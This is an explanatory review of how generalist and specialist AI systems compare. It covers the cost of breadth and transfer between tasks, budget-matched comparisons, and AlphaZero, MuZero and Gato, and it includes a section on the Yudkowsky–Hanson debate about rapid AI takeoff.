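# Generalist and Specialist AI Systems: What the Evidence Shows About Transfer and the Cost of Breadth

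## What breadth means and how its cost is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess engine only plays chess, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT translates, writes computer code and answers exam questions. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "narrow AI" for systems that perform one task or a few very similar ones, and "general-purpose AI" for systems that perform a variety of tasks.

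A broad system, meaning one that handles many tasks, may do each task worse than a system built for that task alone, or it may do better because what it learns on one task helps with another. Researchers have found both outcomes, sometimes with the same network, and the result depends in large part on what they held equal in the comparison. A task here means a problem with its own inputs and measure of success, such as one Atari video game or one kind of exam question.

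### Networks, weights and training

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Two networks with the same layout can do different tasks, such as playing chess and translating, if their weights differ. Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, which are the weights plus some other learned numbers. Size limits a network's capacity, which is how much it can learn and store.

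During training, software runs the network on examples, measures the error (the "loss"), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct answers. The network acts, for instance in a game, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

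Developers build most language models in stages. The first stage, pre-training on a huge and varied collection of text, takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data. It can suit the model to one task, as when a developer fine-tunes a general model on radiological images, or make it more useful in general. In distillation, a "student" network learns by imitating the outputs of a "teacher" network, which is usually larger.

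### Methods, generalists and specialists

People call a system "general" for at least two reasons, and only one of them bears on the cost of breadth.

A general method is a learning procedure that works on many tasks but may produce a separate trained system for each. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by one procedure but with different weights for each game. A generalist is one trained system that performs many tasks with the same weights. DeepMind's Gato is an example. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that this single network plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. AlphaZero's success is evidence that one procedure can master several games, but it can't show whether one network could learn all three without playing any of them worse, because each network learned only one game.

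A specialist is a system trained, or trained further, for one task or domain. The radiology model above is a specialist even though it began as a general model. A chess engine with no broad training is also a specialist, and we can call this kind a "narrow system."

The cost of breadth concerns a model's weights, and product labels are a poor guide to those. Bengio and colleagues give a customer-service chatbot as an example of one company building on another company's general-purpose system, so a product that looks specialized can rely on one. They also describe ChatGPT as a combination of several models of different sizes behind one interface. A product that does nearly everything therefore need not be a single set of weights.

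### Cost of breadth and transfer

Write $S_i$ for a system's score on task $i$, where higher is better. The cost of breadth on that task is

$$\text{cost}_i = S_i(\text{specialist}) - S_i(\text{generalist}).$$

The cost is positive when the specialist does better on a task and negative when the generalist does better, which means that breadth helped on that task.

Transfer is the effect of one task on another. From task $j$ to task $i$ it is

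$$\text{transfer}_{j \to i} = S_i(\text{training includes } j) - S_i(\text{training leaves out } j).$$

Suppose a network scores 70 at translating Spanish, and 74 when its training also includes Portuguese. Transfer from Portuguese to Spanish is +4. If adding chess moves instead lowers the Spanish score to 69, transfer from chess to Spanish is −1. Transfer can differ by direction, so adding Spanish might raise a network's Portuguese score by more than 4 points. Researchers use "interference" for what goes wrong during training, such as one task pushing a weight up while another pushes it down, and "negative transfer" for the resulting drop in score.

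If a generalist learns only tasks $i$ and $j$, and the specialist is the same network with the same training on $i$ but none on $j$, then the cost of breadth on $i$ is the transfer from $j$ with its sign reversed. With a hundred tasks, the cost on $i$ is the combined transfer from the other ninety-nine, again with its sign reversed. This combined transfer need not equal the sum of the transfers from each task separately. If the specialist is also larger than the generalist or is trained on more data, as in most published comparisons, the cost of breadth also includes the effects of those advantages.

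### Putting different tasks on one scale

Raw scores from different tasks can't be averaged sensibly. Reinforcement-learning researchers therefore rescale them so that random play is 0 and some expert is 100:

$$\text{expert-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for 26 Atari games, with professional human players as the experts. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6, so a system that scores 10 has covered 30.7 of the 35.3 points between them, or 87%. In Breakout, the references are 1.7 and 30.5, so a score of 10 is 29%. These percentages fall below 0 when a system does worse than random play, and they can go far above 100. A score of 400 in Breakout would be about 1,380%. One such result can dominate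 an average over dozens of games, which is one reason to report medians beside means.

The "expert" used for comparison varies from paper to paper. *ANO* (2026) compares with human players on Atari but with an older learning algorithm, TD3, on simulated robots. For Gato, Reed and colleagues used the specialist agents that had generated its training data. They defined 100% as the best average each agent sustained over a long run of episodes, which is slightly above the agent's typical performance.

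When the expert is a specialist network, the cost of breadth is easy to calculate. On a scale where random play is 0% and the expert is 100%, a generalist that scores 80% has a cost of 20 percentage points. But breadth may not account for the full gap, because the expert may have had far more training on that game.

### Equal in what?

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets experimenters reach almost any level of skill at a given task. If a specialist beats a generalist after ten times as much training on the task, the extra training may explain the win. So the comparison needs a matched budget, in which both systems get the same amount of a named resource. The usual candidates are parameters, data per task, total training computation and cost per use, and the result can depend on which one is matched.

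An invented example shows how much the measured cost of breadth can depend on the comparison. Two networks of identical size learn to translate into English. Network G trains on ten languages, with a million sentences of each, and Network S trains only on Spanish. After training, G scores 82 on Spanish. S scores 78 after a million sentences, the same amount of Spanish that G saw, and 88 after ten million, the same total amount of data.

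| Budget held equal | Spanish sentences, G | Spanish sentences, S | Score of G | Score of S | Cost of breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the task | 1 million | 1 million | 82 | 78 | −4 |
| Total training computation | 1 million | 10 million | 82 | 88 | +6 |

Both rows are valid comparisons. If only a million translated sentences existed for the language, equal data would be the right comparison, and breadth would help. Spanish text is plentiful, so breadth hurts for someone who wants only Spanish and has a fixed amount of computation. Someone who needs all ten languages would have to train ten specialists. If the ten together can use only as much computation as G, each gets a tenth of it, so S is again trained on a million sentences and scores 78. "Equal computation" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether it covers one specialist or the full set.

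In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) found a reversal of this kind in real networks. Their five tasks, which included labelling objects, estimating depth and finding edges, all used the same photographs of building interiors. The budget was the amount of arithmetic needed to process one image. They compared each multi-task network both with full-size single-task networks and with single-task networks shrunk until together they used no more arithmetic than the multi-task network.

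| Tasks in the shared network | Against full-size single-task networks | Against single-task networks with the same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

The figures give the shared network's average advantage in loss, so a minus sign means that breadth made performance worse. The four-task network is nearly 11% worse than four full-size specialists but nearly 5% better than four quarter-size ones. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a self-driving car that must produce every output within milliseconds, and the other column is relevant for a user who can run four full networks. These results come from the smaller of the study's two network designs, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems.

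Some recent work routinely matches generalist and specialist models on more than one measure. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that can run at several depths with one set of weights, using more computation per answer at greater depths. It compares this shared model with separate models trained for each depth, first with equal amounts of training text and then with equal training computation. Under equal computation, a deeper specialist is trained on less text because each token takes more computation to process. At the greatest depth, the shared model's prediction loss was 0.0068 nats lower than that of its computation-matched specialist, a very small margin. The specialists differ in the computation they need to run, not in task, so the study is more an example of method than evidence about breadth.

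Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, sorted web text into 16 domains and compared two ways to use a fixed number of training tokens. One was to train a single general model throughout. The other was to train a general model for a while, copy it 16 times, and continue training each copy on its own domain, with a router to pick a copy for each new document. The second approach also requires storing 16 models instead of one. Giving every copy one more token uses 16 tokens in total, so splitting helps only when those tokens lower the average loss more than 16 further tokens of shared training would. Below a certain total number of training tokens, splitting never helps, and this threshold is higher for larger models. Above it, the specialists have a lower average loss, and when the total was large, the single model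 needed up to 50 times as much data to match them.

With equal training tokens, that is a heavy cost of breadth. Compute per answer is also about the same, because only one specialist runs at a time. But the specialists have 16 sets of weights to the generalist's one, and the result might differ against a single model with 16 times the parameters.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why the extra storage matters. Seto and colleagues trained a network of 12.9 million parameters to memorise two invented phonebooks of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, more joint training was always better. When they shared half their entries or none, and training time was limited, accuracy peaked when 20% to 40% of the training was joint and then fell, because the two books together held more than a network of that size could store accurately. The accuracy lost to breadth in this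 case therefore depended on the network's capacity and on how much the tasks had in common.

*Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) separates four budgets that matter in practice: general training, which many domains can share; specialised training, which is done separately for each domain; the computation needed to run the finished model; and the amount of specialist text available. The best small models in the study were pre-trained from scratch for each domain on web text chosen to resemble it, which took up to 130 hours of graphics-processor time per domain. An alternative was to train one large network for up to 650 hours, from which small models could be extracted, and then spend half an hour or less on each domain. At those upper limits, the shared approach takes less total time from about the sixth domain onwards. For the nine domains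 in the study, it would take about 655 hours rather than 1,170, but its predictions were somewhat worse. Whether to share training therefore depends partly on how many specialist models one wants.

Cost per use can shift the advantage back to specialists. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) trains a separate vision model for each place where it will operate, and finds that a small specialist can outperform larger generalists trained on internet data. The small network runs four times as fast. If a generalist already exists and costs $c$ per use, such a specialist costs about $c/4$ and saves $3c/4$ each time. It therefore recovers an extra training cost of $F$ after $F / (0.75c)$ uses. If $F$ equals the cost of three million uses of the generalist, the specialist breaks even after four million uses. A model that runs all day on a camera may reach that number, but one that answers a few questions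 a week will not.

### Breadth and skill in a single number

A different approach is to define a single quantity that rewards both breadth and effectiveness. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls this the "optimization power" concept in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). Legg and Hutter's formula is

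$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, or "agent", and $\mu$ is an environment, in effect a task that gives rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, capped at 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

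The weights have to be unequal, since equal weights can't be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. No program can compute $K$ in general, so in practice the measure has to be approximated.

Legg and Hutter apply their measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. Deep Blue scores very high in the chess environment and low everywhere else, and the chess environment carries little weight because it is complex. Its total score is therefore lower than that of a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. Legg and Hutter rightly consider this the correct result for a measure of general intelligence.

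Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, included resources in the definition of intelligence that gives his 2008 blog post its title, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. "Optimization" means steering events towards a goal, and "cross-domain" means doing so in many different fields. Efficiency is the result divided by the resources the system needed, or by the amount of design work already put into it. Yudkowsky gave no formula comparable to Legg and Hutter's, but dividing by resources is similar to comparing systems on a matched budget.

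*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the Legg–Hutter definition also works as a measure over a restricted set of environments. If ten tasks have equal weight, a specialist that scores 100 on one and 0 on the other nine averages 10, while a generalist that scores 90 on all ten averages 90. The generalist's average is nine times as high, but it scores 10 points lower on the specialist's own task. The specialist would have the higher weighted average only if that task carried more than 90% of the weight.

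Dividing each system's score by the resources it used can reverse the ranking. If the generalist took 20 times as much computation to train, it scores 4.5 points per unit of computation, compared with 10 for the specialist. This ratio still doesn't measure how breadth affected performance on any one task.

The cost of breadth is the difference between a generalist's scores and those of specialists on the same budget, so the generalist's average alone can't measure it. Suppose a generalist scores 90 on each of ten tasks. If the specialists would score 100 on each, breadth lowers the score by 10 points per task. If they would score 85, because each lacks what can be learned from the other nine tasks, breadth raises the score by 5 points per task.

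A high average also doesn't require a generalist. Ten specialists, with a switch that sends each task to the right one, would average 100 in the more favourable case. Legg and Hutter's definition would count them as one very capable agent, because it places no limits on an agent's internal workings. Measuring the cost of breadth requires training those specialists on a stated budget and comparing their scores with the generalist's on each task.

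## One learning method for many games: AlphaZero and MuZero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. It beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0 (Silver et al., *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). Less than two months later DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its successor, MuZero, added 57 Atari video games in 2019. AlphaZero and MuZero are general methods rather than generalist systems, because a separate network is trained for each game. Their results show how well a general method can do against programs built for one game.

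### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value, $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The network's weights start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. In training it runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation begins at the current position and works its way down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

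$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)} .$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the network's probability for that move. $N(a)$ counts the simulations that have tried the move, and $N$ counts those that have tried any move from this position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) give this rule for MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero's search closely follows AlphaZero's, and its $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the new value to update the averages for all the moves that led there.

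Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position with two sensible moves. Move A has had 80 visits, with an average value of 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a network probability of 0.7. Move B has had 20 visits, with an average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.3. Adding each move's exploration bonus to its average value gives 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 for A and 0.55 + 0.18 = 0.73 for B. The next simulation therefore tries B, although its average value is slightly lower. A move's bonus shrinks each time it is visited, so most simulations end up on moves whose average value stays high.

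When the search ends, the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. With counts of 80 and 20, these are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, whereas the network had proposed 0.7 and 0.3. AlphaZero draws its move from these new probabilities during training, and in matches it simply takes the most visited move. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

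$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result. If the network predicted 0.3 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search. In the example it is 0.526, and it would fall to 0.500 if the network output 0.8 and 0.2. The last term, in which $k$ is a small constant, penalises large weights.

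This works because the search looks ahead and so usually plays better than the network alone. The network learns to predict the search's moves, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. Nothing in the cycle is specific to chess or Go, but it does need a game with a clear result that the program can play against itself an enormous number of times. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games.

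### Removing what was specific to Go

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) adapted AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero treated every Go game as a win or a loss, so it only needed to estimate the probability of winning. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, so it can handle draws. Go's rules also stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight and randomly rotated or reflected positions during the search. AlphaZero does neither, because chess lacks this symmetry: its pawns only move forwards.

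Other changes simplified the procedure. AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new network won 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero continually updated a single network. DeepMind had also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically, while AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration and, in the final version, the schedule for the size of the training steps.

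AlphaZero still relies on some game-specific knowledge. It has the complete rules and uses them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The researchers also designed an encoding for each game. A chess position enters the network as 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, and a Go position as 17 grids of 19 × 19. The outputs cover 4,672 possible moves in chess, 11,259 in shogi and 362 in Go. This type of network suits Go particularly well, because Go's rules are local and identical across the board, but it also worked for chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

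### The matches and the objections

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against a leading program for each game: Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero. In the first matches, each program had one minute per move. Stockfish and Elmo each used 64 threads and a 1 GB hash table, which stores positions already analysed. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips.

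*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports new matches. Each program now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish and Elmo used 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero used four TPUs and 44 cores.

| Game | Opponent | First match, 100 games | Later match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
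| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |

Chess experts had good reasons to distrust AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers printed a response from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who objected that a fixed minute per move disabled Stockfish's code for choosing when to search longer. He added that the version was a year old, ran with more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had a hash table far too small for that many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop.

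Nakamura's point confuses training with play. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games, but AlphaZero needed only four during the match. Romstad had a stronger case when he called the widely reported "4 hours of learning" misleading, because four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single TPU.

The later match dealt with most of this. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish could manage its own time and had a 32 GB hash table and endgame tablebases, which list perfect play for positions with few pieces. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a variant with a strong library of opening moves.

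But Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57.5% in the later one. Its lead in Elo, the standard measure of playing strength, therefore fell from about 100 points to about 52.

The hardware objection can't be fully answered, because Stockfish can't run on TPUs, the kind of chip DeepMind designed AlphaZero for. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so they searched very different numbers of positions in the same time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero. These results are strong evidence of AlphaZero's playing strength, but they don't compare the two programs with equal computing resources.

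The Go match was much closer to a controlled comparison. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero ran on the same kind of machine with the same time limits, after 700,000 training steps each. AlphaGo Zero also took advantage of Go's symmetries, but AlphaZero still won, so making the method more general did not visibly weaken its play at that length of training. AlphaZero did not play the version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for 3.1 million steps.

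### How chess engines answered

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, and for a while it was roughly as strong as Stockfish. Stockfish's developers kept their fast search and in 2020 added a small neural network, NNUE, to evaluate positions. The older evaluation relied on concepts that experts had defined and tuned, such as king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network learned from the engine's evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network runs efficiently on ordinary processors because a typical chess move changes only part of the calculation.

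In fast test games the network added more than 80 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into a score of about 61%. That gain is larger than AlphaZero's 52-point lead in the later match, but the two figures come from different conditions and different versions of Stockfish, so we can't tell from them who would have won a rematch. Stockfish did later pull away from Leela.

This complicates the use of AlphaZero as an example of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that exploit computation beat built-in human knowledge. Learned evaluation replaced handwritten evaluation, but the engine that became the strongest also kept much of its chess-specific engineering.

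### MuZero learns a model of the game

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules to determine which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. For many practical problems, such as controlling a robot, nobody has a perfect set of rules to supply. MuZero learns a substitute, made of three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

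The function $h$ converts observations, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, a set of numbers that represents the situation. Given a hidden state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. Given a hidden state, $f$ outputs move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. The search works much as before, except that it uses $g$ to look ahead.

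To train these functions, MuZero feeds five consecutive moves from a recorded game through $g$, one at a time. It compares the predicted rewards with the actual rewards, the predicted values with the results, and the predicted move probabilities with the search's choices. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so it can leave out, for instance, a background that doesn't affect the score. MuZero is still given the legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it simulates.

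MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although its network had 16 blocks of layers and AlphaZero's had 20. MuZero also played Go as well with its learned model as a program that searched with the real rules, even when given up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training.

The Atari results use the expert-normalised scale, with human testers as the experts. Across 57 games, MuZero had a median score of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. A version of MuZero limited to 200 million frames of play per game had a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program with that amount of data.

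A high median score can hide complete failures. In the detailed scores from Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero beats the human testers in 51 games and does worse in six. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, almost nothing in Venture and 3% in Pitfall, and it was worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. The full-scale version also needed 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. The Atari results compare MuZero with R2D2, another general learning method, so only the board games compare its approach with programs that people had engineered for one game.

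MuZero's settings also differed between board games and Atari. For example, it ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a stricter test of generality because it used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment. It trains the network that chooses actions on sequences of events imagined with that model, and it doesn't search a tree before each action. It did better than specialised methods across these tasks, and it learned without human examples to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps. DreamerV3 was also trained separately on each task.

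### A separate network for each game

The scientific paper reports that Silver and colleagues trained separate instances of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, starting each time from random weights. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), blurred this separation by calling the program "a single system" that taught itself three games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well. As built, the chess network couldn't even accept a Go position, because its input grids differ in size and number from those needed for Go.

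MuZero's training details indicate that each game had its own network. Schrittwieser and colleagues list 1,016 TPUs for each board game and 40 for each Atari game, and they report the amount of play and the learning curves game by game. The Atari scores therefore come from 57 networks. Each trained for 12 hours, for a total of about 27,000 TPU-hours, which is the budget a single network for all 57 games would have to match.

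With little adjustment, one learning method equalled or beat programs that experts had refined for a particular game, in some cases over decades. Someone who wants a strong chess program can use a general method to train a specialist, which loses no performance by having to learn other games too.

These results don't show whether learning several games makes a network weaker, or by how much, because they include no network trained on all three games. Testing this would require training one network on chess, shogi and Go, then playing it against the three separate networks on a stated budget. The joint network might be weaker because it would have to divide its capacity among the games, or stronger because chess and shogi have a lot in common.

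### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson long disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky took the possibility seriously, while Hanson expected slower progress, spread over many companies that build and trade specialised parts. In October 2017, before AlphaZero existed, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new Go program supported his side, and Hanson replied.

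Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that the expertise people have accumulated in each field should prevent AI from advancing quickly in many fields at once. As a counterexample, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which played better without centuries of human Go expertise. Hanson answered that computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He counted AlphaGo Zero as another, but said that most problems still require complicated combinations of tools.

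Yudkowsky's premise looks stronger after AlphaZero, since the same method went on to replace handwritten knowledge in chess and shogi. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, also sides with Yudkowsky about Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that modern AI systems turned out not to need. Still, Go, chess and shogi all have exact rules, unlimited practice and an undisputed winner. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans had the same closed game to learn from, yet needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. That is a fair point about the speed of learning once data is available, but it doesn't help much in a field like medicine, where the data can take years to collect.

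Yudkowsky also argued that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory shouldn't get far ahead, because adapting AI to a field takes components from many firms. Yet DeepMind had pulled far ahead with a design simpler than its predecessors. Later events in chess partly support both of them. DeepMind did leap ahead, but volunteers reproduced the method, and Stockfish recovered with an evaluation technique that shogi programmers had introduced. This sharing of methods is quite close to the trade in components that Hanson had in mind.

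Go programs had also improved quickly, going from not threatening professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI system improving itself. Hanson accepted that narrow fields often see rapid progress but said the real issue was how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. The distinction between a method and a generalist supports Hanson here, because AlphaGo Zero's three days of training produced skill only at Go. The support is limited, however, because a laboratory with enough hardware could quickly apply a general method to many tasks by doing separate training runs at the same time, without building a generalist.

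Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo clearly wasn't a general AI and lacked whatever makes humans so versatile. He argued that if AI progress would be slow and specific to each field even with that versatility, it shouldn't have been this fast without it. Hanson thought that one capable system built mainly from one simple tool was little evidence either way, and that systems both strong and broad would provide the best evidence.

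Hanson was right that a Go program can't show how complicated a broad system has to be. But "little" seems to understate the evidence from a method that then worked on many other games. That success should raise anyone's confidence that simple methods can achieve a lot. It counts as some evidence by Hanson's own standard, since AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists large, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance among the things that could change his mind.

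The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented that much of Yudkowsky's post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. They too beat many specialised algorithms using a simple standard design and a great deal of computation, even without fine-tuning. They are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than AlphaGo Zero was, because each performs many tasks with a single set of weights.

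## One network for hundreds of tasks: Gato

DeepMind's Gato (2022) tested whether one network can learn many tasks together without doing worse at each of them, a question AlphaZero left open. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on Atari alone, and it beat the average human player in almost twice as many games as Gato did. It's still unclear why, because the two networks probably differed in how much they were trained on Atari as well as in whether they were trained on other tasks.

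### Turning everything into tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Like them, it predicts the next token, so Reed and colleagues had to write every kind of input and output as a sequence of tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0.
- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A picture of 80 by 64 pixels gives 20 patches.
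- A button press becomes a whole number below 1,024. It shares that number with some piece of text, and the network has to tell them apart from context and position.
- A continuous quantity, such as the turning force on a robot's joint, goes into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000. A force of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.

Each moment of a game or robot episode becomes a run of observation tokens, followed by a separator and the action tokens. When Gato controls a robot, it outputs the action one token at a time. Software converts the tokens back into joint movements, the robot moves, and the new observation joins the end of the sequence. The network can take in 1,024 tokens at once, which is less than a minute of most games.

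This scheme still needs some design work for each kind of action. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes an agent that plays games through an ordinary keyboard and mouse, cites this as a reason not to consider Gato a truly universal interface.

Gato's loss is a language model's loss with a mask:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s^{(b)}_l \mid s^{(b)}_1,\dots,s^{(b)}_{l-1}\right).$$

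Here $s^{(b)}_l$ is token $l$ of training sequence $b$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns to it given the earlier tokens. The mask $m$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. A recorded button press adds 0.69 to the loss if the network assigns it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The patches of the game screen add nothing, so Gato is not trained to predict what the screen will show next.

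Reed and colleagues left open whether predicting observations would help. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) later tested this in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, using JAT, a smaller open-source agent modelled on Gato. On six tasks, a very small weight on predicting observations raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's, while a large weight slowed learning.

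Gato must also identify its task, which the observations don't always reveal. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has the same arm, controls and observation format whether the goal is to close a window or press a button. Reed and colleagues therefore added a prompt from another episode of the same task to the start of a quarter of the training sequences. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the goal is visible. In the control tests, Gato received a successful demonstration as its prompt. JAT has no prompts, and it failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it couldn't identify the task.

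### Learning from specialists, and the ceiling this sets

Gato learned Atari from recordings of other agents' play. For each game, a separate agent first learned by reinforcement learning over 200 million steps. Other agents did the same for many of the simulated robots, and a single agent supplied the recordings for all the levels of DM Lab, a collection of 3D mazes and puzzles. Reed and colleagues generally kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert score, and trained Gato to predict the recorded actions. This is close to distillation, with many teachers and one student, so the specialists still have to be trained before Gato can learn from them.

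Gato learns by imitating recordings, so if it imitated them perfectly, it would perform about as well as the agents that made them. Its loss doesn't include rewards, so training doesn't favour a better move that the demonstrator never made. An imitator can still do better than its demonstrator by avoiding some of the demonstrator's random mistakes. In one block-stacking test, Gato was fine-tuned on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations and slightly outperformed the agent that had produced them. But imitation gives no reason to expect Gato to far outperform the specialists.

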